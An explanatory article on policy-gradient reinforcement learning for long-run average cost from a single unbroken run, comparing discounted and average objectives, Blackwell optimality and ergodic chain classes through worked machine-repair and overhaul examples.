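# Policy gradients for long-run average cost, learned from one run without resets

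## One unbroken run instead of many episodes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing their costs. Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that use a set of adjustable numbers to determine how the program chooses actions. They estimate how the expected cost would change if each number moved slightly, then shift the numbers in the direction that lowers the cost.

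Most of the theory behind these methods assumes that the program gets many separate attempts, as when it plays a game to the end and then starts a new one. A server handling a stream of requests or a power plant feeding a grid runs continuously, without such restarts. For systems like these, the sensible measure of performance is the average cost per step over the long run, and the program has to improve from a single record of its own operation.

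### A machine that breaks

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the system is in some state, and the learner chooses an action and incurs a cost. The system then moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A state therefore has to include everything from the past that affects what happens next. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a in each state s. Many papers maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, but a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the results carry over.

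A minimal example is a machine that is either working (W), at a cost of 0 per step, or broken (B), at a cost of 1 per step. While it works, the learner has nothing to decide, and the machine breaks with probability a = 0.1 at each step. (This a is a fixed number, not the action in π(a|s).) While it is broken, the learner can either repair it, and it works at the next step, or wait, and it stays broken. The policy chooses repair with probability b = 0.3.

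A fixed policy determines how actions are chosen, so the sequence of states becomes a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The matrix P_π contains its transition probabilities.

| | to W | to B |
|---|---|---|
| from W | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| from B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Over a long stretch the share of time the machine spends in each state settles down. These long-run shares form the stationary distribution d_π. To find it, note that the machine must break as often as it returns to work, so 0.1 · d(W) = 0.3 · d(B). The shares add up to 1, which gives d = (0.75, 0.25). In matrix form the condition is d_π P_π = d_π: one more step leaves the shares as they were. The lengths of the spells agree with this. A working spell lasts 10 steps on average and a broken one 3⅓, and 3⅓ is a quarter of 13⅓. (Not every system settles in this way regardless of where it starts;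 those that do are, roughly speaking, the ergodic ones.)

The average cost ρ(π) is then 0.75 · 0 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.25, or a/(a + b) for general a and b. Repair is free here, so always repairing is clearly best, and setting b = 1 lowers the average cost to 1/11, about 0.09. This example is useful because we can work out by hand how each quantity responds to a small change in b, then check the general formulas against the answer.

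### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

A game of Go ends, and the next one begins from an empty board regardless of what happened in the last. Each game is an episode, and a reset is the outside intervention that returns the system to a starting state. Performance over an episode is the sum of its costs. In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, Zhang and Ross (2021) contrast Go with continuing tasks, such as queues and robot locomotion, which have no natural end. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes the same distinction between tic-tac-toe and industrial process control, where the learner has a single lifetime.

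In a server queue, the state might be the number of waiting requests, the action a processing speed, and the cost a mix of delay and electricity. Traffic determines when the queue empties, and the operator cannot return it to an earlier state. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) lists inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as other cases where the designer does not control the environment.

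Even where resets are possible, they take work. A robot learning to close a door needs somebody to open it again after every success. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) say in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that resets usually happen every 100 to 1,000 steps, which on a robot means a few seconds to a few minutes of unattended work. A laboratory could more reasonably arrange a reset every few hours or days, which would mean 100,000 to a million steps between resets.

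Episodic training doesn't count resets against the learner, and a learner can exploit that omission. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, turned a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, into a continuing task in which being stood up again after a fall was just another step. The robot learned to dive forward, fall and be put back on its foot, which earned a higher average reward than hopping. It hopped properly only after they removed a constant bonus from the reward and subtracted 500 for each fall.

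### Following the gradient of a policy

Suppose the policy π_θ depends on adjustable parameters θ; for the machine, θ could be b itself. The classic recipe for improving such a policy is episodic REINFORCE, which comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Run an episode and add up its costs to get a total C. For each step t of the episode, compute the gradient of log π_θ(Aₜ|Sₜ), which is the direction in which to move θ so as to make the action Aₜ more likely in the state Sₜ, and add these up as well. Multiply the two sums. The product is a noisy estimate of the gradient of J(θ), the expected total cost of an episode, and averaging over N episodes reduces the noise:

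∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(Aₜ,ᵢ | Sₜ,ᵢ)

The method then takes a small step in the opposite direction. High-cost episodes reduce the probability of the actions they contain more than low-cost episodes do, and over many episodes this difference changes the policy.

Let q_θ(x) be the probability of an entire episode x, with total cost C(x). The expected cost is J(θ) = Σₓ q_θ(x) C(x), and its gradient is Σₓ C(x) ∇q_θ(x). Multiplying and dividing by q_θ(x) turns this into Σₓ q_θ(x) · C(x) ∇ log q_θ(x). This is an expectation over episodes, so the average of C(x) ∇ log q_θ(x) over sampled episodes is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The trick is older than REINFORCE, and *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) traces it to work on simulation in the 1960s. The probability q_θ(x) is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability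 for each action, and the system's probability for each transition. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ, so the others drop out of the gradient. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the system's transition probabilities, such as the machine's 0.1 probability of breaking.

The shortest possible episode on the machine starts in B, includes one decision by the learner, and ends after the cost of the second step. Repairing gives C = 1 and waiting gives C = 2, so the expected cost is 2 − b and its true derivative is −1. The derivative of the log-probability is 1/b = 3.33 for repair and −1/(1 − b) = −1.43 for waiting. REINFORCE multiplies this derivative by C, so its estimate is 3.33 in 30 percent of episodes and −2.86 in the other 70 percent. The mean is exactly −1, but neither estimate is close to that, and the estimate from repair has the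 wrong sign.

Williams allowed for a baseline, a number subtracted from the total before the multiplication. Any baseline that does not depend on the actions leaves the mean unchanged, and a good one reduces the variance. Subtracting 1 in the example changes the two possible estimates to 0 and −1.43 and lowers the variance from about 8 to 0.43. Williams still found the episodic version especially slow in simulations, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over every past action. One fix is to multiply each action's term only by the costs that come after it, since an action cannot affect earlier costs; Baxter and Bartlett give this form.

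### What a reset supplies

The episodic recipe relies on resets to provide independent samples and a starting distribution that covers the states, to free the learner from traps, and to keep the total cost finite so that the learner can measure it exactly.

Averaging over N episodes reduces the noise because the episodes are independent draws. Without resets, as Farrahi and Mahmood point out, each stretch begins wherever the last one ended. On the machine, the states at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 1 − a − b = 0.6, so 1,000 consecutive steps estimate the average cost only about as precisely as 250 independent observations would. In *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026) name this dependence as the main technical difficulty of a single run. They say most earlier guarantees for the average-cost problem avoid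 it with strong assumptions, such as independent data or a simulator that can generate a next state from any state and action on request. Such a simulator is a stronger assumption than a reset, because it amounts to a reset to any state at every step.

A longer run doesn't make REINFORCE's gradient estimate more reliable if the whole run is treated as one episode. REINFORCE multiplies the total cost by a sum of log-probability terms, and both the cost and the number of terms grow with the length of the run. Without a baseline, the noise in this product grows faster than the gradient. Even with the expected total cost as a baseline, the noise grows as fast as the gradient, so a run of a million steps gives an estimate no more reliable, relative to the size of the gradient, than a run of a thousand.

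If every episode begins in a state drawn at random from the whole set, every state gets some data, however badly the current policy behaves. To measure how well a starting distribution covers the states, theorists divide how often the best policy visits each state by the probability of starting there, and take the largest of these ratios. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses this measure to characterise how hard the exploration problem is, and *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) observes that with a uniform start it can never exceed the number of states.

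Discounted problems, in which a factor γ below 1 shrinks the weight of a cost with each step of delay, have this protection even in a run that never ends. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) explain in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* that the first step alone carries a fraction 1 − γ of the total weight, so no state's share can fall below 1 − γ times its starting probability. With γ = 0.9 and a coin toss between W and B at the start, each state keeps at least 5 percent under any policy. The long-run average gives the first step no weight, so it has no such floor, and how often the learner sees each state depends on its policy. On the machine, as b rises from 0.3 to 1, the share of time in B falls from 25 percent to 9 percent, which leaves the learner with less data about the only decision it has to make.

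An agent in an unbroken run can also get trapped. Hopper cannot get up once it has fallen, and a robot arm can push an object beyond its own reach. Without a reset, such a mistake is permanent. Resets also help with traps that the agent could in principle escape. Wan and colleagues ran four standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms without resets on five simulated robots, chosen or altered so that they could always recover. They compared the results with versions in which a random reset occurred on average once in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. Without resets, a humanoid robot that had to stand up spent long periods in one small region of poor postures. Rare resets meant that it did not have to find its own way out.

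For the swimming robot tested by Wan and colleagues, rare resets raised three of the four algorithms' margin over a random policy by 370, 465 and 1,384 percent, though these figures are slightly inflated because they use the best of three reset rates. But the swimmer covered more of the state space without resets than with them. One joint angle drifted from 0 to −50 radians, so the algorithm kept receiving unfamiliar values for familiar postures. When the angle was wrapped into a single turn, the same three algorithms improved by 347 to 1,608 percent without resets. For the swimmer, then, much of the benefit of resets came from keeping the learner near familiar states, which a better description of the state also achieved.

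The failure of Farrahi and Mahmood's robot arm was more expected. The arm had to reach a series of targets, either with a reset every 50 steps or with none. Without resets, most of the ten runs learned far more slowly or failed, and the arm often sat still or got stuck at its joint limit. Making the policy more random whenever performance stalled recovered much of the loss. The algorithms in both studies discount future costs, so these experiments test the effect of removing resets but not of switching to an average-cost objective.

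The end of an episode also lets the learner add up a finite list of costs, which gives an exact, unbiased measurement of what that attempt cost. On an endless run the total is infinite, as *Dynamical System Optimization* (2025) notes when it turns to the average, so it cannot be used to rank policies. Over 1,000 steps the machine costs about 250 with b = 0.3 and about 91 with b = 1, but over an unlimited number of steps both totals are infinite. Dividing by the number of steps makes the policies comparable again, at 0.25 and 0.09 per step. The learner still has to decide when to stop counting the consequences of a particular repair. In a discounted problem, Arda and Eryilmaz note, it can stop at a suitably random time and still get an unbiased estimate. The average has no such stopping time because it weights all steps equally. Cutting the sum short therefore introduces an error, whose size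 depends on how quickly the influence of the chain's earlier state fades.

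## The long-run average cost compared with discounted cost

The average cost of a policy π is a limit. Add up the expected costs of the first N steps, divide by N, and let N grow:

ρ(π) = lim (N → ∞) (1/N) · E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1}]

Here cₜ is the cost at step t. If the long-run shares of time d_π don't depend on the starting state, ρ(π) is also the expected cost of one step with the state drawn from d_π. The machine's 0.25 was calculated this way. The formula divides by N because the total cost grows by about ρ(π) per step, as Arda and Eryilmaz note.

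Discounting keeps the total finite by multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. The discounted cost from a starting state s is

V_γ(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | S₀ = s]

With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Researchers call 1/(1−γ), which is ten here, the effective horizon. It roughly measures how far ahead costs still matter to the sum.

The two objectives are on different scales, but multiplying V_γ by 1 − γ makes them comparable. The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so (1−γ)V_γ(s) is a weighted average of the expected costs, with the heaviest weights at the start. As γ rises, the weights flatten. The first 100 steps carry 63 percent of the weight at γ = 0.99, just under 10 percent at 0.999 and 1 percent at 0.9999. Any fixed opening stretch eventually counts for nothing, and only the long run is left:

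(1−γ) V_γ(s) → ρ(π) as γ → 1

On the machine with repair probability 0.3, the scaled discounted cost at γ = 0.9 is 0.196 if the machine starts out working and 0.413 if it starts out broken. At γ = 0.99 the two figures are 0.244 and 0.268, close to the average of 0.25 and to each other. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, explain the convergence with a formula that goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell in 1962:

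V_γ(s) = ρ(π)/(1−γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ → 1

Here h(s) is the relative value of s, the expected sum of each step's cost minus ρ(π) when the run starts at s. Multiplying the discounted cost by 1 − γ gives ρ(π) plus terms that shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. In *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Hu and Zhang bound the gap between the scaled discounted value and the average by a constant times 1 − γ. The constant is large if the starting state affects the chain for a long time.

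### Patching or overhauling a worn part

When γ is well below 1, the policy with the lower discounted cost can have the higher long-run average cost. Suppose a worn part can be patched for 1, which lasts one step, or overhauled for 3, after which it runs at no cost for four steps before it is worn again. Always patching costs 1 per step on average, while always overhauling costs 3 every five steps, or 0.6 per step. Patching still has the lower discounted cost if γ is small enough.

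Starting from a worn part, the discounted cost of patching forever is 1/(1−γ), and that of overhauling is 3/(1−γ⁵).

| γ | patching | overhauling | overhauling, times 1−γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.33 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 61.2 | 0.612 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 601.2 | 0.601 |

To find where the order flips, compare one overhaul with the five patches that would cover the same five steps. Patching is cheaper if

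1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ < 3

The left side rises from 1 at γ = 0 to 5 at γ = 1 and equals 3 at γ ≈ 0.74. Below that value, the savings from the free steps are discounted too heavily to offset the cost of the overhaul.

Discounting can favor a policy with infinite total cost over one with finite total cost. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), a walker has to get from cell 0 to cell 5 of a line. The five steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15, and there is no further cost after that. Pushing against the wall at cell 0 costs 1 per step forever. Yet for γ below about 0.916, pushing against the wall has the lower discounted cost, so the optimal policy under discounting never reaches the goal.

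### How close to 1 is close enough

In the overhaul example, every γ above 0.74 gives the same best policy as the average cost. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the lowest discounted cost from every state for all γ above some threshold below 1. Blackwell proved that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the proof that, with finitely many states and actions, a policy that minimizes discounted cost for every γ close enough to 1 also minimizes average cost. For a fixed policy π, the discounted costs solve the linear equations V_γ = c + γP_πV_γ, where c lists the expected one-step costs and P_π contains the transition probabilities. Each V_γ(s) is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' costs from the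 same state. Unless that difference is zero everywhere, it equals zero at only finitely many values of γ. There are finitely many states and finitely many deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in a given state), so above some γ less than 1 the ranking of the policies from each state no longer changes. A policy that is best there stays best as γ approaches 1. Multiplying its discounted costs by 1 − γ and letting γ go to 1 shows that it also has the lowest average cost.

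This suggests minimising the average by running a discounted method with a large enough γ, but it is hard to know how large γ must be. If the overhaul costs 30 and is followed by 49 steps at no cost, the averages are still 1 and 0.6, but the threshold rises from 0.74 to about 0.977. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that, in general, the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a learner does not know beforehand.

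Raising γ until the best policy stops changing isn't a safe test either. For any even number of chosen values of γ between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a problem in which the better of two policies changes at each value. The same policy can be best at 0.9 and 0.99 but not at 0.999.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also correct a common mistake about the threshold. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest γ beyond which *every* discounted optimum is Blackwell-optimal. Suppose there are three options, after which every step is free. Option one saves 1 immediately. Option two saves 6 at the next step and costs 8 at the step after that. Option three saves 8/3 at the next step and costs 16/9 at the step after that. The discounted savings are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². Option one is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upward, so it is Blackwell-optimal. But at γ = 3/4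 option three also saves exactly 1, so a program solving the problem at that γ may return it, although it is worse than option one at every γ nearby. The Blackwell discount factor in this example is therefore 3/4 rather than 1/2.

Their bound on this factor holds for any finite problem with rational costs and probabilities, but this generality makes it very loose. For the five states of the overhaul problem (worn, and four stages of running free), it guarantees the right answer only once γ is within about 10⁻⁴⁷ of 1, whereas the true threshold is 0.74. Double-precision arithmetic rounds a γ that close to 1 to exactly 1. With a known model and exact arithmetic, the bound still gives a polynomial-time algorithm, which is of theoretical interest, but it is little use for learning from a run.

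Learning algorithms also perform worse as γ rises. Zhang and Ross cite reports that the leading deep reinforcement learning methods typically break down when γ gets too close to 1. Kumar, Shufaro and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient* that the bound in a standard guarantee for discounted policy gradients grows with the fifth power of 1/(1−γ), so the guarantee becomes uninformative as γ approaches 1.

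### Costs that the average leaves out

The average has the opposite weakness. Since it divides by an ever larger N, no finite stretch of cost affects it, however expensive.

Suppose the part arrives in a crate, and the operator can fit it for 1 or pay a contractor 1,000 to do it. Either way, the part then goes onto the overhaul schedule and never returns to the crate. Both policies have an average cost of 0.6 and are average-optimal, so an algorithm that minimizes only the average cost does not distinguish between them. Similarly, any route that takes the walker on the line to the goal has an average cost of 0, whether it costs 15 or 15,000 in total.

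The usual tie-breaker is bias optimality. Among the policies with the lowest average cost, a bias-optimal one also has the lowest relative value h(s) from every state. ("Bias" is an older name for the relative value and is unrelated to the bias of an estimate.) For the crated part, the two policies differ only in the first step, so their relative values at the crate differ by 999, and the bias-optimal policy fits the part for 1. On a schedule that cycles, such as overhauling, the running total of excess cost keeps oscillating, so h is defined using the average of the running totals.

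Blackwell's formula shows why a γ close to 1 breaks these ties correctly. If two policies have the same ρ, the terms ρ/(1−γ) cancel, and the difference between their discounted costs tends to the difference in h as γ → 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore bias-optimal as well as average-optimal.

The converse is false. Suppose the operator must pay a one-off fee of 1, either now or one step later. The total is the same, so the relative values tie, but paying later has the lower discounted cost at every γ below 1. The difference is 1 − γ, which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes a sequence of such criteria, indexed by a number m. Average optimality is m = −1, bias optimality is m = 0, and Blackwell optimality is m = ∞. Each criterion separates some policies that tie under the previous ones.

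### Whether the discount matters on an endless run

Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue that the discount has no proper role in the objective of a continuing task. This is a stronger claim than that discounting gives the wrong answer for small γ.

Their argument starts from the definition of an optimal policy under discounting. A policy has one discounted cost for each starting state, and the textbook definition requires the optimal policy to have the lowest cost from every starting state. Such a policy exists if the learner can choose its action in each state independently of the others, but in large problems it can't. A neural network with a limited number of parameters can represent only some policies, and an adjustment that helps in one state changes what it does in others, so there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially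 Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example in which two states look identical to the learner but have different best actions. Making the policy better for one state makes it worse for the other, so the definition doesn't determine which policy to prefer.

To rank the policies, then, one has to combine the costs from different states into a single number, which means choosing weights. One option is the probability of starting in each state. Both papers reject it, because it attaches too much importance to the opening of a run that never ends, and the run may never come back to those states. The natural alternative is to weight each state by the share of time that the policy spends there, which is d_π. Singh and colleagues proved what happens in that case:

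Σₛ d_π(s) V_γ(s) = ρ(π)/(1−γ)

Since d_πP_π = d_π, multiplying V = c + γP_πV from the left by d_π gives d_πV = ρ(π) + γd_πV, and solving for d_πV gives the result. Equivalently, if the first state is drawn from d_π, every later state has the same distribution, so each step has expected cost ρ(π) and the discounted sum is ρ(π)(1 + γ + γ² + …). The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for all policies, so this objective ranks policies exactly as the average does, whatever the discount. Naik and colleagues add that the same holds for any other fixed schedule over time of weights whose sum is finite. With some other weighting of the states, the limit relation leads back to ρ(π) as γ goes to 1.

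The overhaul example shows how much the weighting of states matters. At γ = 0.5, starting from a worn part, the discounted cost is 2 for patching and 3.10 for overhauling. But a part on the overhaul schedule is worn only a fifth of the time. The discounted costs from its five states are 3.10, 0.19, 0.39, 0.77 and 1.55, which average 1.2, or 0.6/(1 − 0.5). A part that the operator always patches is always worn, so its average is 2. Overhauling is therefore cheaper on average by the same ratio as before, 0.6 to 1, even though patching is cheaper at this discount factor when starting from a worn part.

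The identity is a theorem, so the dispute is over the choice of weights. With a fixed starting distribution, the discounted cost is a good objective because it gives each policy one number and γ affects the ranking. Much of the theory of policy gradients uses this objective. Naik and colleagues accept that a fixed weighting could be useful in some applications, though they regard it as an extension of the usual problem. The title of their paper is too strong if it is meant to cover this case.

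A fixed start is the right choice when early costs matter more than later ones. For example, if the costs are sums of money and each step is a year, a discount factor of 0.74 corresponds to an interest rate of about 35 percent, and an operator who has to borrow at more than that is right to keep patching. The argument against discounting seems right for a server that will run for years and makes thousands of decisions a second, because there is no comparable reason to favour its first few minutes.

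Despite the identity, γ can still affect what an algorithm learns. Q-learning, a widely used method that estimates the discounted cost of each action and picks the lowest, compares actions one state at a time and never averages over d_π. With γ = 0.5, it will learn to patch a worn part. Naik and colleagues stress this themselves, with an example of a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps.

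The weights in the identity must also change with the policy. If an operator who currently patches keeps the patching policy's weights, which are all on the worn state, the comparison is again 2 against 3.10 and overhauling wrongly looks worse. Similarly, Baxter and Bartlett show that differentiating the discounted costs while holding d_π fixed does not give the gradient of their weighted average, because d_π also depends on the policy parameters.

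Another reason to keep a discount is that it can help with estimation, even when the goal is the average cost. Baxter and Bartlett use one inside a gradient estimator, where a lower value reduces the noise but adds some bias, and Guo and colleagues call a discount of this kind fictitious. *Reward Centering* also treats γ as a setting of the algorithm, and it removes a constant that grows large in the discounted costs as γ approaches 1. Suppose three states form a loop, with a cost of 3 on one transition and none on the others, so that the average cost is 1. At γ = 0.8 the discounted costs of the states are 6.1, 3.9 and 4.9. At γ = 0.99 they are 101.0, 99.0 and 100.0, so the differences that matter for choosing actions are small next to a constant of 100 that the learner has to estimate first. Subtracting the average cost from every observed cost removes the constant and leaves 1.0, −1.0 and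 0.0. *Reward Centering* tested this with Q-learning on a queueing problem and found that γ could move towards 1 without any loss of performance, while the advantage over ordinary Q-learning grew.

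## When one run reveals the average: ergodic chains and their exceptions

A learner can estimate its policy's average cost from its own record by dividing the total cost so far by the number of steps. On the machine with repair probability 0.3, this running average approaches 0.25 whether the machine starts working or broken. In other systems, it approaches different numbers on different runs, or settles too slowly to give a good estimate from a record of practical length. The outcome depends on which states the chain keeps returning to.

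*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) defines the standard terms. Under a fixed policy, a state is recurrent if the chain is certain to return after visiting it, and transient if there is some chance that it never does. With finitely many states, the recurrent ones form one or more recurrent classes. The chain can get from any state in a class to any other, and it never leaves a class it has entered. A chain is irreducible if all its states form a single recurrent class.

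The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which the chain can return to it. The working machine can still be working one step later, so state W has period 1, meaning it is aperiodic. All states in a recurrent class have the same period.

### The ergodic theorem

If a chain with finitely many states has exactly one recurrent class, then with probability 1

(1/N) · (c(S₀) + c(S₁) + … + c(S_{N−1})) → Σₛ d_π(s) c(s) = ρ(π)

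whatever the starting state. Here c(s) is the expected cost of a step in state s.

To see why, suppose we cut the run at every visit to one recurrent state. The next state depends only on the present one, so the stretches between visits are independent and have the same distribution. They behave like episodes, and by the law of large numbers the long-run average is the mean cost of a stretch divided by its mean length. For the machine, a stretch from one breakdown to the next costs 3⅓ and lasts 13⅓ steps on average, which again gives 0.25. The part of the run before the first visit has a finite length, so its effect on the average vanishes as N grows. Lee and colleagues use the same cuts to get independent samples from a single run.

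The theorem doesn't require the chain to be aperiodic. In the overhaul example, a part that the operator always overhauls goes through the same five states in the same order, so its chain has period 5. If it starts out worn, it is certain to be worn at step 1,000 and certain not to be at step 1,001, so the distribution of the state never converges. The expected cost is 3 at every fifth step and 0 at the others, but the running average still converges to 0.6. Lee and Ryu (2026) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* that the averages of the powers of a transition matrix always have a limit, even when the powers themselves do not. The chain becomes aperiodic if the part sometimes stays in one of its free stages for an extra step, because the cycle can then take five or six steps, and the greatest common divisor of 5 and 6 is 1.

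Having several recurrent classes is a more serious problem, because the running average converges to the average cost of whichever class the run enters. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start sends the system either to a state that costs 0 at every step or to one that costs 1 at every step. ρ from the start is defined as an expectation, so it is 0.5, but every run has a long-run average of 0 or 1.

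### Four classes of problem

So far the policy has been fixed. But a learner changes its policy, so theorists classify each decision problem by the chains its policies can produce.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every policy, the chain is irreducible and aperiodic | A machine for which the operator chooses between a slow repair that succeeds 30 percent of the time and a quick one that succeeds 90 percent of the time |
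| Unichain | Under every policy, the chain has one recurrent class and possibly some transient states | The original machine, where the operator can also wait forever |
| Weakly communicating | Within some set of states, the learner can get from any state to any other under some policy, and every policy leaves all the other states for good | A machine that arrives in a crate and goes to production line X, after which the operator can move it between lines X and Y or leave it where it is |
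| Multichain | None | A start state with two doors, one to a state that costs 0 forever and the other to a state that costs 1 forever |

The original machine is not ergodic because one policy never repairs it. Under that policy the machine breaks once and stays broken, so B is the only recurrent state and W is transient. The chain still has one recurrent class, and the average cost is 1 from either start.

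The two production lines are not unichain. If the policy is to leave the machine where it is, X and Y are separate recurrent classes, and the average cost depends on the starting line. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, call the unichain condition too stringent. When actions have deterministic outcomes, two states in which the learner can stay put are enough to violate it, and joining two unichain problems by one action in each direction generally violates it too. They point out that the unichain condition applies to every policy, while the weakly communicating condition only needs some policy to connect each pair of states.

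In a weakly communicating problem, the lowest achievable average cost is the same from every state. The learner can first travel to the states where the best policy has its lowest average, and the finite cost of getting there doesn't affect the long-run average. In a multichain problem, even the best average can depend on where the learner starts, as *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) points out. In the two-door example, the best average is 0 from the start state and 1 after the learner goes through the wrong door.

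The terms vary between papers. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) gives the usual nesting, in which every ergodic problem is unichain, every unichain problem is weakly communicating, and every weakly communicating problem is multichain, where "multichain" just means general. Dewanto and Gallagher also give a strict sense of "multichain", in which at least one policy produces two or more recurrent classes. The production lines are multichain in the strict sense, but the original machine is not. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) drops aperiodicity from the definition of an ergodic problem. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses "ergodic" for the much weaker property that any state can be reached from any other under some policy.

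It can also be hard to tell which class a problem belongs to. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) reports a proof by John Tsitsiklis that deciding whether a problem is unichain is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. But *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* notes that a program can check the weakly communicating condition in polynomial time. The check starts with a policy that gives every action a positive probability. If this policy has more than one recurrent class, the problem is not weakly communicating. If it has exactly one, *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that the policy's transient states must also be transient under all other policies.

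### A trap that resets hide

Suppose state A costs 0 per step and state T costs 1. In A, the learner takes a risky action with probability ε, which leads to T, a state it can never leave. For any ε above 0, a run that starts in A reaches T after 1/ε steps on average. The zero-cost steps before that don't affect the limit, so the average cost is 1. If ε is 0, the run stays in A and the average cost is 0, so the average cost is a discontinuous function of the policy at ε = 0.

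The average cost is 1 for every ε above 0, so its derivative there is zero and the gradient doesn't show that taking fewer risks would help. Lee and Ryu prove that such jumps can occur only at policies that give some action a probability of zero. Neural network policies usually avoid this case, because their output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Lee and Ryu therefore compare their algorithm with the best that policies giving every action a positive probability can achieve. In the trap example that is a cost of 1, although the policy that never takes the risk has a cost of 0.

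Suppose ε = 0.001 and a reset returns the system to A every 100 steps. After t steps, the probability of being in T is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. The average cost over an episode is about 0.048 per step, roughly a twentieth of the long-run average. Longer runs from A give estimates closer to the long-run average.

| Steps without a reset | Expected average cost |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 |
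| no limit | 1 |

This can reverse the choice between policies. If a safe policy costs 0.1 at every step, the risky one looks better in 100-step episodes but costs ten times as much per step in an unbroken run. Anyone who trains a system in short episodes and then deploys it without resets can make this mistake. More episodes won't correct it, because each one ends before the trap has much effect.

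Resets do help with the missing gradient, however. For small ε, the measured cost in 100-step episodes is about 49.5ε, which rises smoothly from 0, so an episodic learner gets a gradient that favors smaller ε. The learner underestimates how much the risk matters but changes the policy in the right direction.

If the system can instead leave T with probability 0.00001 per step, the chain is irreducible and aperiodic, so it is formally ergodic, and its average cost is 0.001 / 0.00101, or about 0.99. But a visit to T lasts 100,000 steps on average, and the measured cost in 100-step episodes is still about 0.048. A learner with a record of a few thousand steps is therefore in much the same position as before.

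### Episodes as one long chain

Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treats the reset as an ordinary transition that takes the system from the end of an episode to a starting state, whatever the action. The episodes then form one endless chain. Huang assumes that the new starting state doesn't depend on how the last episode went and that episodes have a finite mean length under every policy. Then every policy has exactly one stationary distribution. The policy can get from the start to any state it ever reaches within one episode, so the chain can get from any such state to any other by the end of the next episode.

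Resets therefore guarantee the cuts that the proof of the ergodic theorem needs. With resets, T in the trap example is no longer a trap, because the system leaves it within 100 steps. This chain, whose average cost is 0.048, is a different system from the one without resets.

Huang also shows that the expected total cost of an episode equals the average cost per step times the mean episode length. The two objectives can therefore rank policies differently if the policies produce episodes of different lengths. For example, a policy that finishes in 5 steps at a total cost of 10 has a lower cost per episode than one that finishes in 12 steps at a total cost of 12, but a higher cost per step (2 versus 1).

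If all episodes have the same length, the chain of episodes is periodic. Huang ran many copies of three simulated robots and tracked the distribution of their states over time. The distribution settled after about 2 mean episode lengths for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and after about 24 for a humanoid. It never settled for HalfCheetah, a running robot. When Huang made each episode begin with a random number of idle steps, the distributions for the humanoid and HalfCheetah both settled within about 3 episode lengths.

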